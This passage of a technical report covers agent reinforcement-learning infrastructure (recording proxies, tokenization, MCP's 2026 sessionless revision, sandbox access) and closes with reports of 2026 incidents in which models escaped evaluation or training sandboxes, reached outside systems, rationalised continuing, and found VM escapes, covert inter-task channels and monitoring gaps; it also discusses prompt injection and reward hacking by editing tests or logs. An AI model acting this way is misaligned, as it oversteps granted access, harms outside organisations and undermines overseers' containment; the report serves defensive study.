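5. The proxy saves the reply's log probabilities and token identifiers, the numbers that stand for each token in the model's vocabulary. It returns the reply to the harness.
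6. The harness runs any tool call in the reply and sends a new request with the result added. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the agent stops.
7. The environment runs the task's verification commands, which determine the reward, and the trainer reads the saved record.

According to the comments in Meta's code for the OpenCode proxy, the proxy returns each reply verbatim, so the harness needs no special training mode. OpenEnv also has a "black box" mode without the proxy. That mode can test an agent, but it records no log probabilities.

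The harness can be a commercial product, but the developer has to run the model themselves. According to NVIDIA, hosted models don't expose the token-level data that reinforcement learning needs. A developer can therefore train an open Qwen model inside Claude Code, but not the Claude model that normally runs there.

With hundreds of episodes running at once, the trainer also has to match each request to its episode. OpenEnv puts a separate proxy in each sandbox. The software described in *in process proxy* runs one proxy outside the sandboxes and gives each episode its own web address. This proxy accepts both OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats, so changing the model address is enough to connect OpenCode or Claude Code.

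If the proxy keeps its record in the agent's sandbox, an agent with a shell might be able to edit it, and training would then use false data. Running the proxy outside the sandbox protects the record, but the agent could still send it extra requests, and the replies would enter the trajectory as if the requests had come from the harness.

### Why a text log is not enough

Saving the conversation as text would be simpler, but the same text can correspond to several token sequences. Suppose the model calls a tool named `read_file` and writes the name as `read` followed by `_file`. When the trainer converts the saved text back into tokens, the tokenizer might split it after the underscore:

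| | First token | Probability | Second token | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | `read` | 0.04 | `_file` | 0.95 |
| Re-encoded from the text | `read_` | 0.90 | `file` | 0.98 |

Both versions have two tokens, so a program that only compared their lengths would not notice the mistake. But GRPO trainers commonly weight each token's update by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{token's probability under the current weights}}{\text{token's probability when the model wrote it}}$$

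If the weights haven't changed, the ratio should be 1. Here the trainer would divide the probability of `read_` by the recorded probability of `read` and get 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5. In a successful attempt, GRPO's usual limit on large ratios would cancel the update for this token. In a failed attempt, the standard formula has no upper limit on the ratio, so the trainer would lower the probability of `read_` with 22.5 times the normal weight, even though the model never wrote that token.

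If the log contains no probabilities, the trainer has to compute both from the re-encoded text. Their ratio is then 1, so nothing looks wrong. But after a successful attempt, the trainer makes `read_` more likely, which tends to make `read`, the token the model generated, less likely.

*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) measures this effect on a model with half a billion parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. The experiment split one randomly chosen token in each attempt, about 4% of the tokens, without changing the text. This moved the update 0.556 times as far as a different batch of attempts would have. The paper treats this ratio as a measure of sensitivity, not of the harm in a real training run, where re-encoding may change fewer tokens and attempts are much longer.

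### Joining the calls of an episode

Recording the tokens of each reply does not fully solve the problem, because the harness resends the whole conversation as text with every request. The server tokenizes this text again, so the second prompt may contain `read_` and `file` where the model's first reply contained `read` and `_file`. The second prompt then no longer begins with the same tokens as the first exchange, so the trainer can't simply add the new tokens to the end.

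One solution is to treat every call as a separate training example, with the exact prompt the model received. This is accurate but takes much more compute. If an episode has 50 calls and each adds 500 tokens, the joined conversation has 25,000 tokens, while the 50 separate examples have 637,500 in total. The trainer must also average rewards over episodes, not calls. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed after 10 calls each and six fail after 40 calls each. The mean reward is 0.25 per episode, but an average over calls would give 20/260, or about 0.08.

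*T1* (2026), which trains agents that work in a terminal, joins the calls into one sequence. For training, it keeps the tokens the model originally wrote rather than the harness's re-encoded versions. A small mismatch can remain, because the model wrote its second reply after reading the re-encoded version of its first. *T1* therefore marks which positions match exactly and which the harness re-encoded, and measures how much the trainer's probabilities differ from the recorded ones. It places the reward on the trajectory's final token, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the model wrote.

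*ProRL Agent* (2026) prevents the mismatch by sending the model token IDs instead of text. Earlier replies keep their original tokens, and the software tokenises only new messages, such as tool results. But an existing harness that sends text would need either changes or a proxy that recognises earlier replies and restores their tokens.

Some episodes don't form a single sequence, because a harness may replace old messages with a summary or start a second agent with a fresh prompt. ClawGym II, which trains through unmodified harnesses, arranges the recorded calls as a tree in which calls with the same beginning share a branch, according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning*, a collection of paper notes.

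### Mistakes that the harness repairs

The raw tokens can also show errors that would be missing from a record of executed tool calls. If the model leaves out a closing bracket, a lenient harness may add it and run the call. A log of MCP messages would then contain only the corrected version, and the model would receive the same reward as for a correct call.

Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* put 13 deliberately malformed calls through four public training frameworks, and most of the calls still ran. Snowflake also trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 bug-fixing tasks to test whether it could learn them and retain what it learned. When the trainer checked calls only after the harness had parsed them, the reward levelled off at 74.5% and began to collapse in the 42nd pass through the tasks. When the trainer also checked the raw tokens, training did not collapse and the reward stayed at around 80%.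 These are scores on the training tasks, but they suggest that small formatting errors can accumulate until the harness can no longer repair them.

The same repairs can make a model dependent on its harness. A model that learns to omit brackets because one harness restores them will fail in another harness that rejects calls without them.

### How much the harness affects the result

Buteau, in *train the agent where it actually runs*, gives results for Polar, a framework that trains through a proxy and succeeded *ProRL Agent*. The model was again Qwen3.5-4B, and the figures are the shares of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved on the first attempt:

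| Harness | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | +22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | +4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | +0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | +6.2 |

A model's benchmark score depends on the harness it runs in. Before training, the same model solved nine times as many problems in Qwen Code as in Codex. Snowflake's starting score for this model on the same benchmark was even higher, at 47.4%, although differences in settings such as the turn limit may also have contributed.

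The large gain in Codex probably came mostly from learning to use Codex. In other harnesses, the untrained model could already fix about a third of the bugs. Even after training, it fixed fewer in Codex than it had in any of the other three before training. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the 0.6-point gain in Qwen Code is three more repairs and could easily be chance.

Training in several harnesses might teach skills that work in all of them. ClawGym II improved a Qwen3 model by 9.98 points through OpenClaw and 14.81 through Claude Code, and also trained one model jointly in different harnesses. Testing such a model in a harness left out of training would help show whether it learned a general skill or only the conventions of each training harness.

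Joint training also affects how GRPO should form its groups. If a group contains four attempts at a task that succeed in Pi and four that fail in Codex, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. The trainer would then reinforce whatever the model wrote in Pi, even if the harness alone caused the difference. Comparing attempts only within the same harness avoids this.

The harness may matter less for stronger models. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) examines a test in which Ramp, a business-software company, ran models in their own harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. In the generic harness, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 67.8% to 71.2%, and Claude Fable 5.2 fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, fell from 52.4% to 42.6%. But general ability does not explain the whole pattern. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder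 score 42 and 41 on an index of general ability, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The small open models in proxy-based training are also much weaker than the models that lost little.

Hugging Face's *Introducing harness adapters* (2026) presents adapting a model to a harness as a way to improve both performance and cost. Fewer tool calls are a real saving only if the agent still solves the same tasks. Suppose an untrained agent solves 50 easy tasks with 10 calls each and 50 hard ones with 30 calls each, an average of 20. If the trained agent solves all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones, with the same number of calls per task as before, its average over solved tasks falls by a third, to 13.3, only because it solves fewer hard tasks. Counting calls on a fixed set of previously solved tasks removes this error, but an agent that gives up early would still seem efficient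 unless the success rate on that set is also reported.

### Using a tool protocol and a proxy together

MCP and a recording proxy cover different connections. MCP connects the harness to its tools, and the proxy connects it to the model.

| What training needs | MCP | Recording proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable tools | Yes | No |
| The exact prompt | No | Yes |
| The model's tokens and their probabilities | No | Yes |
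| The tool calls that ran | Yes, for MCP tools | No, only the calls as the model wrote them |
| Reset, isolation and scoring | No | No |

A combined system could run an unmodified harness in a sandbox, connect it to the task's MCP servers and send its model requests through a proxy. It would still need an evaluator and, as in *MCP-Universe RL*, separate data for each attempt. Comparing the proxy's record with the MCP servers' records would show which calls the harness had repaired, because the proxy would record the malformed text and the server would record the corrected request. Many harnesses also have built-in tools for editing files or running commands, and calls to these would appear only in the proxy's record.

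Some software already supports parts of this design. Harbor, a framework for running agents in sandboxes, separates the task and its verifier from the harness and the sandbox. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to train on the same tasks with different harnesses. Hugging Face also plans fuller harness support in OpenEnv. The proxy is unnecessary when a developer doesn't need a particular harness. In OpenEnv's *BrowserGym Harness Rollouts*, for example, the trainer generates each turn itself and converts the model's text into browser actions, so it already has the tokens and probabilities.

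An unmodified harness is also outside the trainer's control, and an update to its instructions or tools can change the task between two training runs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record of which model ran in which version and configuration of a harness. The record would have to cover changes during a run as well, since some agents can edit their own tools and settings.

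## The July 2026 revision of MCP: a protocol without sessions

An update to the tool protocol can also change an environment between two training runs. On July 28, 2026, MCP's maintainers released version 2026-07-28, which removes the handshake that opened each connection and the sessions that could tie a client's requests together. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists these removals first among the changes since the previous version, 2025-11-25.

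### One purchase under two versions

Suppose an agent has to put a kettle in a shop's cart and check out. Under the 2025 version, the client first sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client repeated in a header on every later request. In shortened form:

```http
POST /mcp
{"id": 1, "method": "initialize",
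 "params": {"protocolVersion": "2025-11-25", "capabilities": {},
            "clientInfo": {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"}}}

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3e

POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3e
{"id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "add_item", "arguments": {"sku": "K-7"}}}

POST /mcp
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3e
{"id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "checkout", "arguments": {}}}
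```

Neither tool call names a cart, so the server finds the cart by looking up session `7f3e`, an identifier the model never sees. Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory, but each server's developer chose whether to use session identifiers.

Under the new version, the client can call a tool immediately. Each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field named `_meta`:

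```http
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_basket
{"id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "create_basket", "arguments": {},
  "_meta": {
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"},
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}

{"id": 1, "result": {"resultType": "complete",
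  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "The new basket is bsk_a1b2c3."}],
  "structuredContent": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}}}
```

The model then includes the basket's identifier in both steps of the purchase. Without the headers and `_meta`, these calls are:

```json
{"name": "add_item", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3", "sku": "K-7"}}
{"name": "checkout", "arguments": {"basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3"}}
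```

An identifier used this way is called an explicit handle. The example comes from *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions. MCP has no special type for handles, so `bsk_a1b2c3` is an ordinary string in one tool's result and another tool's arguments.

### Why the maintainers removed sessions

According to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), MCP originally connected a desktop application to a server on the same machine. Companies later ran remote servers as several copies behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. Either the balancer had to keep sending each client to the copy that held its session in memory, or the copies had to share a store of sessions. *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (Van Gent and Smith, 2025) called this a bottleneck for large services.

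Alexander's main objection is that a session had no fixed meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, so a shopping cart stored in the session disappeared before checkout. Many desktop applications kept one session open until the user quit, so separate conversations could share a cart. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, transport maintainers warned that instructions from one conversation could then influence another.

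A session also put all its data in a single scope. If several agents research products for one order, they need a shared cart but separate browsers. With handles, they can all use one `basket_id` while each has its own `browser_id`.

Alexander also reports a survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. It found that 90% of the servers did not refer to session identifiers in their own code and 2.5% used them to store application data. Few servers should therefore need redesigning, but training environments may be overrepresented among those that do because their tools often change data.

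### Effects on training environments

Alexander bases the argument on chat applications, agent orchestration and cloud servers, not on reinforcement learning, so the effects on training are inferences from the new rules.

Giving each attempt its own container, as *MCP-Universe RL* does, should still isolate data, because the container's address identifies the episode. But an upgrade can break the server inside the container. In Vaswani's example, which uses a beta version of the TypeScript development kit, the software creates a new server object for every request. If the environment's author stored the cart in that object, the cart would be gone by the next call, even with only one agent in the container. The cart has to be stored in a database or in memory that outlasts the request.

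A shared server that separated episodes by `Mcp-Session-Id` needs another key. PROVE's training software already assigns its own identifiers. Alternatively, a trainer could give each episode its own access token, and the server could store data under the token's owner. Either way, the model doesn't have to handle the key.

A model that has to pass the key as an argument can leave it out or copy it wrongly. Alexander says current models copy identifiers reliably but gives no error rate. A model that copied a handle correctly 99% of the time would make 20 calls without a mistake in about 82% of episodes. A misspelled handle normally produces an error, which the model can correct, but a valid handle for the wrong basket produces a successful call with the wrong result.

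The handle can also drop out of the model's context. Alexander raises this problem for harnesses that summarise long conversations. AgentWorldModel's trainer normally showed its models only the three most recent turns, so a model that created a basket and then spent four turns comparing kettles would no longer see the basket's identifier.

GRPO would also train the model to copy the handle, because the handle is part of the text the model writes. This is useful if the agent will work with handles after training. If not, the harness could remove `basket_id` from the schema shown to the model and fill it in before sending each call.

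The server also has to check who may use a handle. Alexander recommends checking the handle together with the caller's credentials on every call. But during training, all eight attempts at a task may use the trainer's single credential, so the check would let one attempt change another's basket. Giving each attempt its own credential would prevent this. For servers without authentication, Alexander recommends random handles of at least 128 bits. These would be impractical to guess, but an agent could still use another attempt's handle if it found it in a shared log.

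Handles outlive connections, so the trainer has to find and delete each episode's data. A trainer that starts 256 episodes every ten minutes could accumulate about 37,000 abandoned baskets if they expire after 24 hours. The evaluator also has to match each basket to its attempt. If the agent creates two baskets in one attempt, checking only the first could give the wrong reward.

Broken connections can also cause wrong rewards. The new version no longer lets a client resume an interrupted response, so the client must send the call again as a new request. Vaswani warns that tool calls can still have side effects. If a bank completed a transfer just before the connection broke, repeating the call could pay the landlord twice, and the trainer would penalise the model for the harness's retry.

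Training should be simpler because a server can no longer add tools to its list as a side effect of a call, as a database server might have done after the agent connected. The trainer can therefore fetch the list once for 256 episodes on a shared server, provided the episodes have the same permissions and the list hasn't expired. An environment that offers different tools in different episodes would have to select them in the harness or by credential.

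### Slow tools and the Tasks extension

Some tool calls, such as a long test suite, take minutes. The Tasks extension lets a server return an identifier immediately and finish the work later. A "task" here is one slow tool call, not the assignment that a trainer gives an agent. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the exchange works as follows:

1. The client declares in its request that it supports Tasks.
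2. If the server expects the call to take long, it returns a result of type `task` with a `taskId`.
3. The client calls `tasks/get` at intervals until the status is `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.
4. If the status is `input_required`, the client sends the missing information with `tasks/update`.

The 2025 version included an experimental form of Tasks in the core protocol. Its `tasks/result` method kept a connection open until the work finished. The new version avoids this by polling. The maintainers also dropped `tasks/list` because, without sessions, many servers can't identify which tasks belong to a caller, according to Model Context Protocol.

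A trainer can't treat `completed` as success, because that status also covers tool results with `isError` set to true. The harness should probably poll for updates itself. If the model had to request each update, checking a six-minute test suite every ten seconds would take 36 turns, more than a third of the 100 that *MCP-Universe RL* allows for fixing a bug.

Cancelling a task doesn't guarantee that the work stops. A server may acknowledge the cancellation request and still finish the work, so a slow tool could change data after the trainer has reset the environment for the next episode. Destroying the container would stop work running inside it, but not work running on an outside service.

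### Roots and Sampling

The revision also deprecates Roots, which let a client tell a server which directories were relevant, for example by declaring `file:///work/shop`. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes such declarations as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism".

A server on the user's machine runs with the permissions of a local account. If that account can read a file of passwords in another directory, the operating system will open the file for the server, whatever the client declared. The specification said servers should respect the declared boundaries, but only file permissions or a sandbox could enforce them.

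The maintainers deprecated Roots because few clients supported it and servers could ignore it. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) is therefore wrong to describe it as the protocol's "one structural enforcement point". Roots is still in the protocol and can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027. The maintainers recommend passing directories as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration instead. Neither replacement confines a server by itself, so a training environment needs a sandbox under either version of the protocol.

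Sampling, which the maintainers also deprecated, let a server request text from the client's model. Few clients supported it, and a malicious server could use it for prompt injection. Servers that need a model should now call a provider directly. In training, the server would need network access and an API key to do this, and a proxy that recorded only the harness's requests would miss those calls.

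### Authorisation from 2024 to 2026

MCP's authorisation rules use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use a service without the user's password. An authorisation server issues a token, and the application presents it with each request. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation framework |
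| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Tokens intended for a particular MCP server |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents recommended for registering clients |
| July 2026 | Dynamic client registration deprecated and issuer checks added |

The June 2025 change addresses malicious servers. If a weather server could obtain a token meant for a bank, it could act as the customer at the bank. The client now has to name the intended server when it requests a token.

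The issuer check guards against a different attack. A client connected to many MCP servers may deal with several authorisation servers, and a malicious one could trick the client into handing over a login code issued by another. The authorisation response can now name its issuer, and the client must check that name if it is present. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include it, so a response without a name can still pass. A later version is expected to require clients to reject such responses (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

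With the handshake gone, servers that require authentication must authenticate every request. They must also reject any request whose headers don't match its body, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Otherwise, a gateway that reads only the headers could approve a call to `search` when the body calls `transfer_money`.

### The dispute over handles

In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision shifts security duties from the protocol to developers and endpoints. A handle appears in the conversation, unlike a session identifier, which stayed in a header, so a malicious instruction in a support ticket could get the model to reveal the handle or use a different one. Pik made a similar argument before the release. Her employer, Backslash, sells software that monitors the machines that agents run on.

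Alexander accepts that handles will appear in more places, including chat logs, but says this creates no new class of vulnerability. MCP's Python development kit looked up sessions by their identifier without checking that the caller had created them, so another logged-in user who obtained the identifier could take over the session. Pik's claim that the old identifiers were bound to a user was not true of that software.

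Kale is right that developers have to do the checking. The protocol can't enforce Alexander's advice on handles because it doesn't distinguish a handle from any other string. But the old protocol didn't reliably provide this protection either.

The recommended check stops one customer from using another's basket, but it can't detect when an agent has chosen the wrong one of its own user's baskets, a limit that neither side discusses. If a malicious instruction made the agent check out a different basket belonging to the same customer, the handle and the credentials would both be valid.

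### Adoption

The official development kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version the day it was released. Model Context Protocol lists cloud companies and software vendors that support it but no training frameworks, so it is unclear how far trainers have adopted it.

A trainer and its environments don't have to upgrade together, because a client that supports both versions can fall back to the old handshake. But in the compatibility mode that Vaswani describes, an upgraded server accepts older clients without preserving their sessions. A trainer that had not upgraded might connect normally, but the cart would then be empty at checkout, and the evaluator could record this as the model's failure. To preserve sessions for older clients, a server has to keep its old request handler running beside the new one.

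## Code, web and file access during training: practice and incidents at AI developers

A tool list only partly determines what an agent can reach during training. The rest depends on the machine that runs the agent's code, the files on that machine and the network connections that the developer leaves open. DeepSeek describes some of its choices in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on one of its open models. It trained the model on four kinds of agent task:

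| Task | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

In a "real" environment, the agent used working tools, such as web search services, coding tools and Jupyter (which runs Python code and displays the results). About 95% of the 85,267 tasks had real environments.

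### How DeepSeek built its tasks

DeepSeek built each code task from a GitHub issue and the change that resolved it. A setup agent installed the packages the repository needed and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept the environment only if the original change made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail.

For the search tasks, agents explored obscure subjects on the web and wrote questions about them. Other agents then proposed answers. DeepSeek kept a question only if a checking agent confirmed the reference answer and found all the proposed answers wrong, which left hard questions with known answers.

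The general tasks resemble those in AgentWorldModel. An agent with a shell and a search tool collected data, put it in a database, and wrote tools, tasks and checks. In one task, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the second day's budget depends on the hotel price. The model gets 14 tools for looking up information such as hotels and weather, and one for submitting the plan. The agent that built the environment therefore had much wider access than the task requires.

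DeepSeek allowed each reference solution to use only the task's tools and ordinary computation, without reading the database directly. This proves that the tools are sufficient to solve the task. The report says it also ensures that the task can be solved only through the tools, but an agent that also had a shell in the same sandbox might still query the database itself.

DeepSeek then kept only the general tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter removes many impossible tasks, but a task with a faulty check can get through because a false success also counts. The filter also keeps some tasks that are too hard to be much use. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being kept, but a GRPO group of eight attempts at it would contain a success only about 8% of the time.

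Other developers use real tools too. *REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for search agents, used live tools to create example trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. Its agents could use Google's web search, Google Scholar, Google Maps, a tool for opening pages and a Python sandbox. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on Alibaba's ROME model, describes a system in which ROLL trains the model, ROCK runs the sandboxed environments, and iFlow CLI is the harness. Because these parts are separate, a developer could tighten the sandbox without changing the training method.

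### What each kind of access is for

| Access | Use in training | Risk to the reward | Risk to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Running tests, building programs, analysing data | The agent can change the tests or read the expected results | Any program it starts can try to open a connection |
| Files | Reading and repairing code | The files may include the solution | Private data can leave the sandbox if a connection is open |
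| Package installation | Adding libraries that the image lacks | A new version can break the tests or already contain the repair | The package service is itself a network connection |
| Live web | Practising research on current pages | Pages change and may contain answers | The agent can submit forms, overload sites or attack them |
| Stored web pages | Practising research on fixed pages | A missing page can make correct research fail | Low, if the server with the pages has no outside connection |
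| Credentials | Using search services and outside accounts | Attempts that share an account can change one another's data | The agent can do whatever the account permits |

Several of these risks arise only when an agent has more than one kind of access. A password in a file is harmless if the agent can't use it or send it anywhere, but it becomes dangerous once the sandbox has a network connection. A developer who adds one kind of access therefore has to review the others.

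Credentials are the easiest to separate from the agent. A search service usually requires a key, and an agent with a shell could read a key kept in its sandbox. If an MCP server outside the sandbox holds the key and adds it to each request, the agent never receives it. But the agent can still use the key's permissions through the server's tools, so the key should permit only what the task needs.

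### Live pages and stored pages

On the live web, an agent learns to deal with current search results, broken links and contradictory pages. These conditions can also differ between attempts that GRPO compares. Suppose a question asks who heads a company, and the company replaces her while eight attempts are in progress. All eight agents read the company's page correctly, six before the change and two after. If the evaluator still expects the old name, the six get an advantage of +0.58 and the two get −1.73.

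Web access may also let an agent copy a task's answer instead of working it out. DeepSeek's code tasks, for example, come from GitHub, where the original fixes are usually public. Blocking the repository's page would not block copies on other sites. Even without network access, an agent could find the fix if the repository in the sandbox includes later commits.

Stored pages solve the first problem, since every attempt uses the same text. They also make the second easier to control, because the developer can search the collection for answers before training starts. But the collection is incomplete. If a question requires three pages and each has an independent 90% chance of being in the collection, all three will be available for only about 73% of such questions.

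A missing page does more harm when the model can guess the answer, because if one of eight agents guesses correctly from memory and the others fail, training reinforces guessing over research. A developer can avoid this by writing questions from pages already in the collection and checking that an agent can reach each page through the search tool.

OpenAI's offline search feature for ChatGPT customers has similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, the model can use a web address only if the page is in OpenAI's index or cache, and the feature does not suit work that depends on the latest information. A saved page also can't process an order or change an account, so to practise these actions offline, an agent needs a working imitation of the service, like the synthetic applications in AgentWorldModel.

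### Packages installed before training

An agent that repairs software rarely has to download libraries during the episode, even if it needs dozens of them. DeepSeek's setup agent installed them when it built each environment, and tests confirmed that they worked. Training can then start from a finished image. This also makes attempts comparable, because a package released halfway through a run can't change test results.

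Prebuilt images also prevent a simple way of cheating. If the task is to fix an old bug in a public library, an agent with a package installer could download a newer version in which the maintainers had already fixed it. The hidden tests might then pass even though the agent had written no code.

Some tasks require the agent to install packages, for instance when choosing a suitable library is part of the work. For these tasks, a developer could offer a local store of approved packages in fixed versions. The store is safer than the open internet only if the agent can't make it fetch more material from outside.

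### What a tool schema can restrict

How much an input schema limits the agent depends on the tool:

```json
{"name": "transfer_money",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "properties": {
   "to_account": {"enum": ["B-42", "B-43"]},
   "amount_cents": {"type": "integer",
                    "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000}}}}

{"name": "run_command",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object", "properties": {
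   "command": {"type": "string"}}}}
```

The first schema allows two recipients and at most 50 euros per transfer. If the server enforces it, an agent can't send a negative amount, which a generated banking application might wrongly accept. But the schema applies to each call separately, so ten valid calls could still move 500 euros. A limit on the total has to be in the server's code.

The second schema accepts any text, so a command that sends a file to another computer is as valid as one that runs the tests. Checking the text for forbidden words is unreliable, because a harmless-looking command can start a program that does something else. File permissions and network rules, by contrast, apply to what the program does.

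A narrow tool list can remove much of this risk. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) evaluated several agents, one of which had only three tools, for listing a repository's structure, searching the code and reading a file. It had no shell and could not write files. A file-reading tool's schema may still accept any path, so the tool's code has to reject paths outside the repository. If the container includes only the repository, a mistake in that code exposes much less.

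OpenAI uses several layers of isolation for agents that need a shell. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a container restricts which files and processes a program can reach. The container runs inside a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, so a program that escapes the container does not automatically control the physical server. Firewalls limit the connections that leave the server. These layers work regardless of how the agent phrases its tool call.

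### Incidents in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems they were not meant to access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents under evaluation had left their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for answers to a cybersecurity exam, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI later explained that it had turned off internet access for some sandboxed tasks but had let models install packages through a third-party service. After the incident, it stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before restarting it.

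A second OpenAI disclosure in July also concerned an evaluation. A model was working to improve the training of a small language model, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI cites the case as an example of a model that looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, and it later found a fourth. All four occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. The most serious case affected 15 outside systems and a security company's database, according to Anthropic. Anthropic paused cyber evaluations by outside partners and set new conditions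 for them.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the network worked as intended, but permission to use the internet did not determine which systems the model was allowed to interact with.

During training on September 20, a model that OpenAI had confined to stored web pages used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped frontier training and strengthened its containment.

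Developers did not always notice such incidents quickly. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company for taking about three months to notice an April incident. The fourth incident occurred in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further case of similar or greater severity. This is some evidence that Anthropic's training had no comparable incident, but the first scan could have missed relevant transcripts, and an earlier search had missed those containing the fourth case. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

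### Whether the models knew

Anthropic first described its incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the systems they attacked were simulated. Its assessment became less favourable after it replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model's actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

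The prompts contributed to this. If a developer writes "You do not have internet access" and the agent then reaches a website, the agent has reason to think the website is part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore tells the company's evaluation partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which remains correct even if the network is misconfigured.

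Better training helps, but containment is still necessary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

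### Training after OpenAI's pause

OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on October 1, eleven days after the incident, and announced this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release.

OpenAI's restriction on live internet access during training remains. Agents in training can still use browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but only with stored web content and other agents they are authorised to contact. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI plans to keep this rule until its safeguards justify wider access, and that it has not specified what improvements that would require. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) still described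 frontier training without live internet access as the responsible approach.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says that the model in the September incident found a way out of the offline environment that used the stored web. The stored web therefore existed before the incident, although some press reports present it as a response. Removing live web tools had not been enough to keep the model offline.

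OpenAI had kept some connections that its training cluster needed for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. During the pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents search its own systems for weaknesses. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited forms of internet access. They also found ways out of virtual machines and a way to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

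OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is weaker than saying they found no route at all, because it relies on monitoring as well as containment. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

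Physically disconnecting the data centres would remove most of the remaining routes. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said this would require research teams at data centres around the world and questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

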